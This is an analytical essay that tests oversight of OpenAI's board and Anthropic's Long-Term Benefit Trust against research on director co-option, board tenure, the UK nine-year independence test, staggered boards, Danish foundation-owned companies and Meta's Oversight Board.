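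OpenAI's nearly all-independent board is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The study suggests that formal independence does little when directors join after the chief executive. The size of the effect can't be applied to OpenAI, because OpenAI Group had no public share price in October 2026 and its directors are supposed to react to unsafe decisions as well as poor returns. But the effect arises because people find it hard to dismiss someone who helped to appoint them, which doesn't depend on profit.

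The measure works less well for Anthropic. It uses a director's arrival date as a proxy for the chief executive's influence over the appointment, which is reasonable when he approves every candidate. But Anthropic's trustees elected Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and probably Chris Liddell, and the fourth co-opted director, Yasmin Razavi, held a seat that belonged to investors (see loops). None of the four would count as co-opted if the term covered only directors chosen by management.

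Trustees can be co-opted, just as directors can. All of Anthropic's trustees are co-opted if the term means appointed after the chief executive took office, since the Trust didn't exist when Amodei became chief executive. If it means chosen by the company, only Neil Buddy Shah is, because Anthropic's board selected him and other trustees selected the rest. Neither measure captures the company's influence through consultation, which could be large or negligible.

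Arrival dates also don't show what later happens to the people who appointed a director. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee when Narasimhan joined the board, is now an executive whom that board supervises. Two of the three trustees in office when Hastings joined have also left. A director whose appointers have left may feel freer to use his own judgment, but he also has less reason to worry about what the Trust will think.

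Since the listing, the founders decide who fills the seat that investors used to control. That seat is now easier to classify, because whoever holds it will be co-opted in the ordinary sense. The Trust's fourth seat is a mixed case, because filling it requires the nominating committee's consent.

### Whether co-option does any good

Later research has found both harm and benefit. Miah and co-authors (2025) link co-opted boards to more anti-takeover provisions (rules that make it harder for outsiders to replace a board), higher executive pay and poor financial performance. They also report that good governance and more women on the board and in management reduce the harm.

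The finding about takeover rules suggests that co-option can reinforce itself. Directors who owe their seats to a chief executive may adopt rules that protect him, which then make both him and them harder to remove. OpenAI's two-thirds requirement for dismissing the chief executive fits this pattern, since most of the board had joined after Altman when it took effect. But the requirement was part of a restructuring that two attorneys general examined, and a single example is weak evidence.

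By contrast, *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds that companies with such boards innovate more, mainly where the co-opted directors are independent. It also says that these boards tie the chief executive's pay and job less closely to performance, but argues that this is useful because an executive who fears dismissal after one bad year will avoid research that may take ten years or fail. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, reports that some researchers see co-option as a contract that encourages innovation, while others see co-opted directors as part of the chief executive's own network, protecting him from shareholders.

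Both readings could be correct about ordinary companies, because a protected chief executive can take both good risks and bad ones. For a frontier AI company, the benefit is harder to judge. More innovation may mean more capable models sooner, which could be what an overseer should slow down. A secure chief executive could also delay a profitable release for safety reasons without fearing for his job. Which of these happens depends on what he wants, and the studies of co-option don't measure that.

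### Length of service and company performance

Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, found that company performance rose with outside directors' average tenure up to a point, then fell. The quality of decisions such as acquisitions followed the same pattern. The usual explanation is that directors spend their first years learning the business and later become too comfortable with its managers.

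Chief Executive's *Why 9 Years Is a Lucky Number for Board Director Tenure*, which describes an earlier draft of the study, puts the best average tenure at about nine years. That draft used 13,989 yearly observations of 2,158 American companies between 1998 and 2010. Their boards averaged 9.2 members, and about 85% had a majority of outsiders.

Good performance might affect how long directors stay, for instance if successful companies see no reason to replace anyone. Huang and Hilary therefore looked at companies where a director had died suddenly, which changes average tenure for a reason unrelated to results. If directors have served 15 years on average and one with 25 years' service dies, the average moves towards the best level of nine years. Share prices tended to rise after deaths that moved the average towards that level and fall after deaths that moved it away. This makes a causal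 effect more believable, although investors were also reacting to the loss of a particular person.

By this standard the AI companies' overseers are very new. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's four trustees had served an average of 15 months, and OpenAI Group's eight outside directors about 2.7 years. Both bodies are early on the rising part of the curve, where the risk is that members don't yet know enough to challenge management. For now the Trust would gain more from keeping good trustees longer than from a strict term limit.

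Average tenure is also not very informative for a body of four. If Shah left, the average would fall by half, and the Trust would lose its only trustee from its first year.

We have little reason to expect nine years to be the right number for these bodies. Knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, which suggests a shorter period. But trustees have other jobs and see the company only occasionally, so they probably take longer to learn how it works than a full-time regulator would. The study also measures success by company value and accounting results, and a board could raise both by letting a company take risks that the public bears. Members of a mission-driven body also seem likely to learn first and grow complacent later, but nobody has shown when that change happens.

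### The British nine-year test

The UK Corporate Governance Code, which applies to many companies listed in London, lists more than nine years on the board among the circumstances likely to impair a director's independence. The company can still call such a director independent, but it has to explain why. The code also says that a chair should normally step down within nine years of first joining the board.

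The test matters because the code requires at least half the board, not counting the chair, to be independent, and reserves seats on the audit and pay committees for independent directors. A long-serving director can stay, but the company may need to appoint someone else to meet these requirements. Anthropic's Trust has no comparable category of independent trustees, so classifying trustees as non-independent after nine years would change nothing unless a rule depended on that classification. A nine-year limit on service would first affect Shah, in 2032.

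Neither AI company has to follow the British code. If OpenAI did, D'Angelo would be the first director to fail the test, when he reaches nine years in 2027. He is the only outside director on OpenAI Group's board whom the co-option measure treats as clearly independent of Altman, and it does so because of the same long service that would count against his independence under the code.

Both tests use dates to guess how close a director is to management. The nine-year test makes more sense at a company that changes its chief executive every five or six years, where a long-serving director may have become close to management in general. Under a founder or another chief executive who stays for decades, removing the longest-serving directors leaves only people who joined the board after the chief executive arrived. D'Angelo's vote to dismiss Altman in 2023 is better evidence of his independence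 than either date, though he also took part in the agreement that brought Altman back.

### Staggered boards and company value

Researchers have argued for two decades about whether staggered boards harm shareholders. *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, by Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen (2005), found that American companies with staggered boards had lower market values than comparable companies without them. Coles and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Olubunmi Faleye, which found that chief executives' pay depended less on performance under staggered boards. But weak companies may be more likely to want the protection of a staggered board, which could explain their lower values. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe (2017) followed changes within companies over several decades and found no evidence that adopting a staggered board lowered value. Companies that relied on innovation, or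 on lasting relationships with employees and customers, tended to gain from it.

Anthropic resembles that last group, but the favourable result gives little support to the staggered terms it plans for the time after the founders' share. The studies measure market value, which doesn't show whether staggered terms would keep the trustees from replacing a director who had stopped serving the mission.

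### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations control many large Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. These *industrial foundations* have no owners or members. Typically, a founder gave the foundation a controlling stake in the company. At many of these foundations, the sitting directors choose their successors, as OpenAI's do. Their charters usually give them two purposes, running the company well and giving money to science or other public causes.

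*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compares foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies and finds that the foundation-owned ones replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. This suggests that a self-perpetuating owner that investors cannot vote out can look after a business for a very long time.

Management turnover may be low because a patient owner sensibly ignores a bad year, or because a comfortable one puts up with a mediocre chief executive when nobody is pressing it to act. The longer survival of foundation-owned companies somewhat favours the first explanation. But founders tend to give foundations successful businesses they badly want to preserve, and these might have lasted under another owner too.

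Survival is also a poor test of whether an AI company has fulfilled its mission, because the company could last a century by releasing dangerous products profitably. A brewer that lasts that long while funding research has done most of what its founder wanted.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than a hundred such companies in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021). They measured "managerial distance", roughly how separate the foundation's board is from the people running the company. Companies with more distance performed better. They argue that a separate board sees the business much as an outside owner would, and judges the results without defending its own past decisions.

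This result bears on OpenAI, whose foundation and company boards overlap almost completely. The Danish evidence suggests that such overlap is harmful even when profit is the only goal, and the case for separating the boards looks stronger if the Foundation must sometimes stop the company from making money. Anthropic's trustees are separate from the company's board, which gives them more distance from the company, but they have much less information than a typical Danish foundation.

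Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can act quickly when enough of its directors sit outside the company. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the company's board disagreed about how many directors to replace. The board's chair and six other independent directors left, and within a month shareholders had elected a new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had once been the company's chief executive. The change showed that the foundation's control was real, but it also made the foundation less separate from the company it oversees.

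The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, also supervises Danish foundations that run or control businesses. It can remove their directors in serious cases, and they need its consent to change their charters. They also have to publish annual accounts. Two state attorneys general oversee OpenAI in a similar way, although neither has to approve every change to the Foundation's rules.

The record of Danish foundations therefore shows that self-perpetuating owners can do well when the state can intervene and outsiders can read the accounts. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's Trust, which has neither safeguard, because nobody knows how much the foundations' success depends on this oversight.

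### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is another body of outsiders that a technology company set up to check itself. It reviews Meta's decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram, but it doesn't elect company directors or dismiss executives. It publishes the rules that Anthropic keeps private.

Under the charter of Meta's Oversight Board, members can serve at most three three-year terms. Meta put an initial $130 million into a separate trust, which pays the members and formally appoints them. The trust can remove a member early for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case. Meta, the trust and a majority of the board's members must all agree to any change to the charter.

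If each member has a 90% chance of renewal, the formula gives an expected service of 8.1 years with this limit and 30 years without it. A member who annoys the company also has more protection than one of Anthropic's trustees under the terms published in 2023. She faces renewal every three years instead of every year, and the charter says she can't be removed for her decisions, though it doesn't stop the board's trust from declining to renew her because of them.

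The Oversight Board publishes its decisions with reasons, so outsiders can look for signs that long-serving members have become gentler with Meta. They can't do this with the Trust, whose main decisions are appointments it rarely explains in detail. The Board's openness doesn't seem to have done Meta any obvious harm, which makes it harder to argue that a company must keep its overseers' terms of office secret. The length of a term doesn't need to be private, although some of the Trust's discussions do, such as whether to replace a director.

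Secure terms haven't given the Oversight Board much power over Meta's largest choices. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy advice. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Oversight Board later criticised the company for acting hastily. Anthropic's trustees have a much stronger legal power, but they are much less secure in using it.

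The Oversight Board is also too young to show whether its term limit works. Its first members took office in 2020, so nobody will reach the nine-year limit before 2029.
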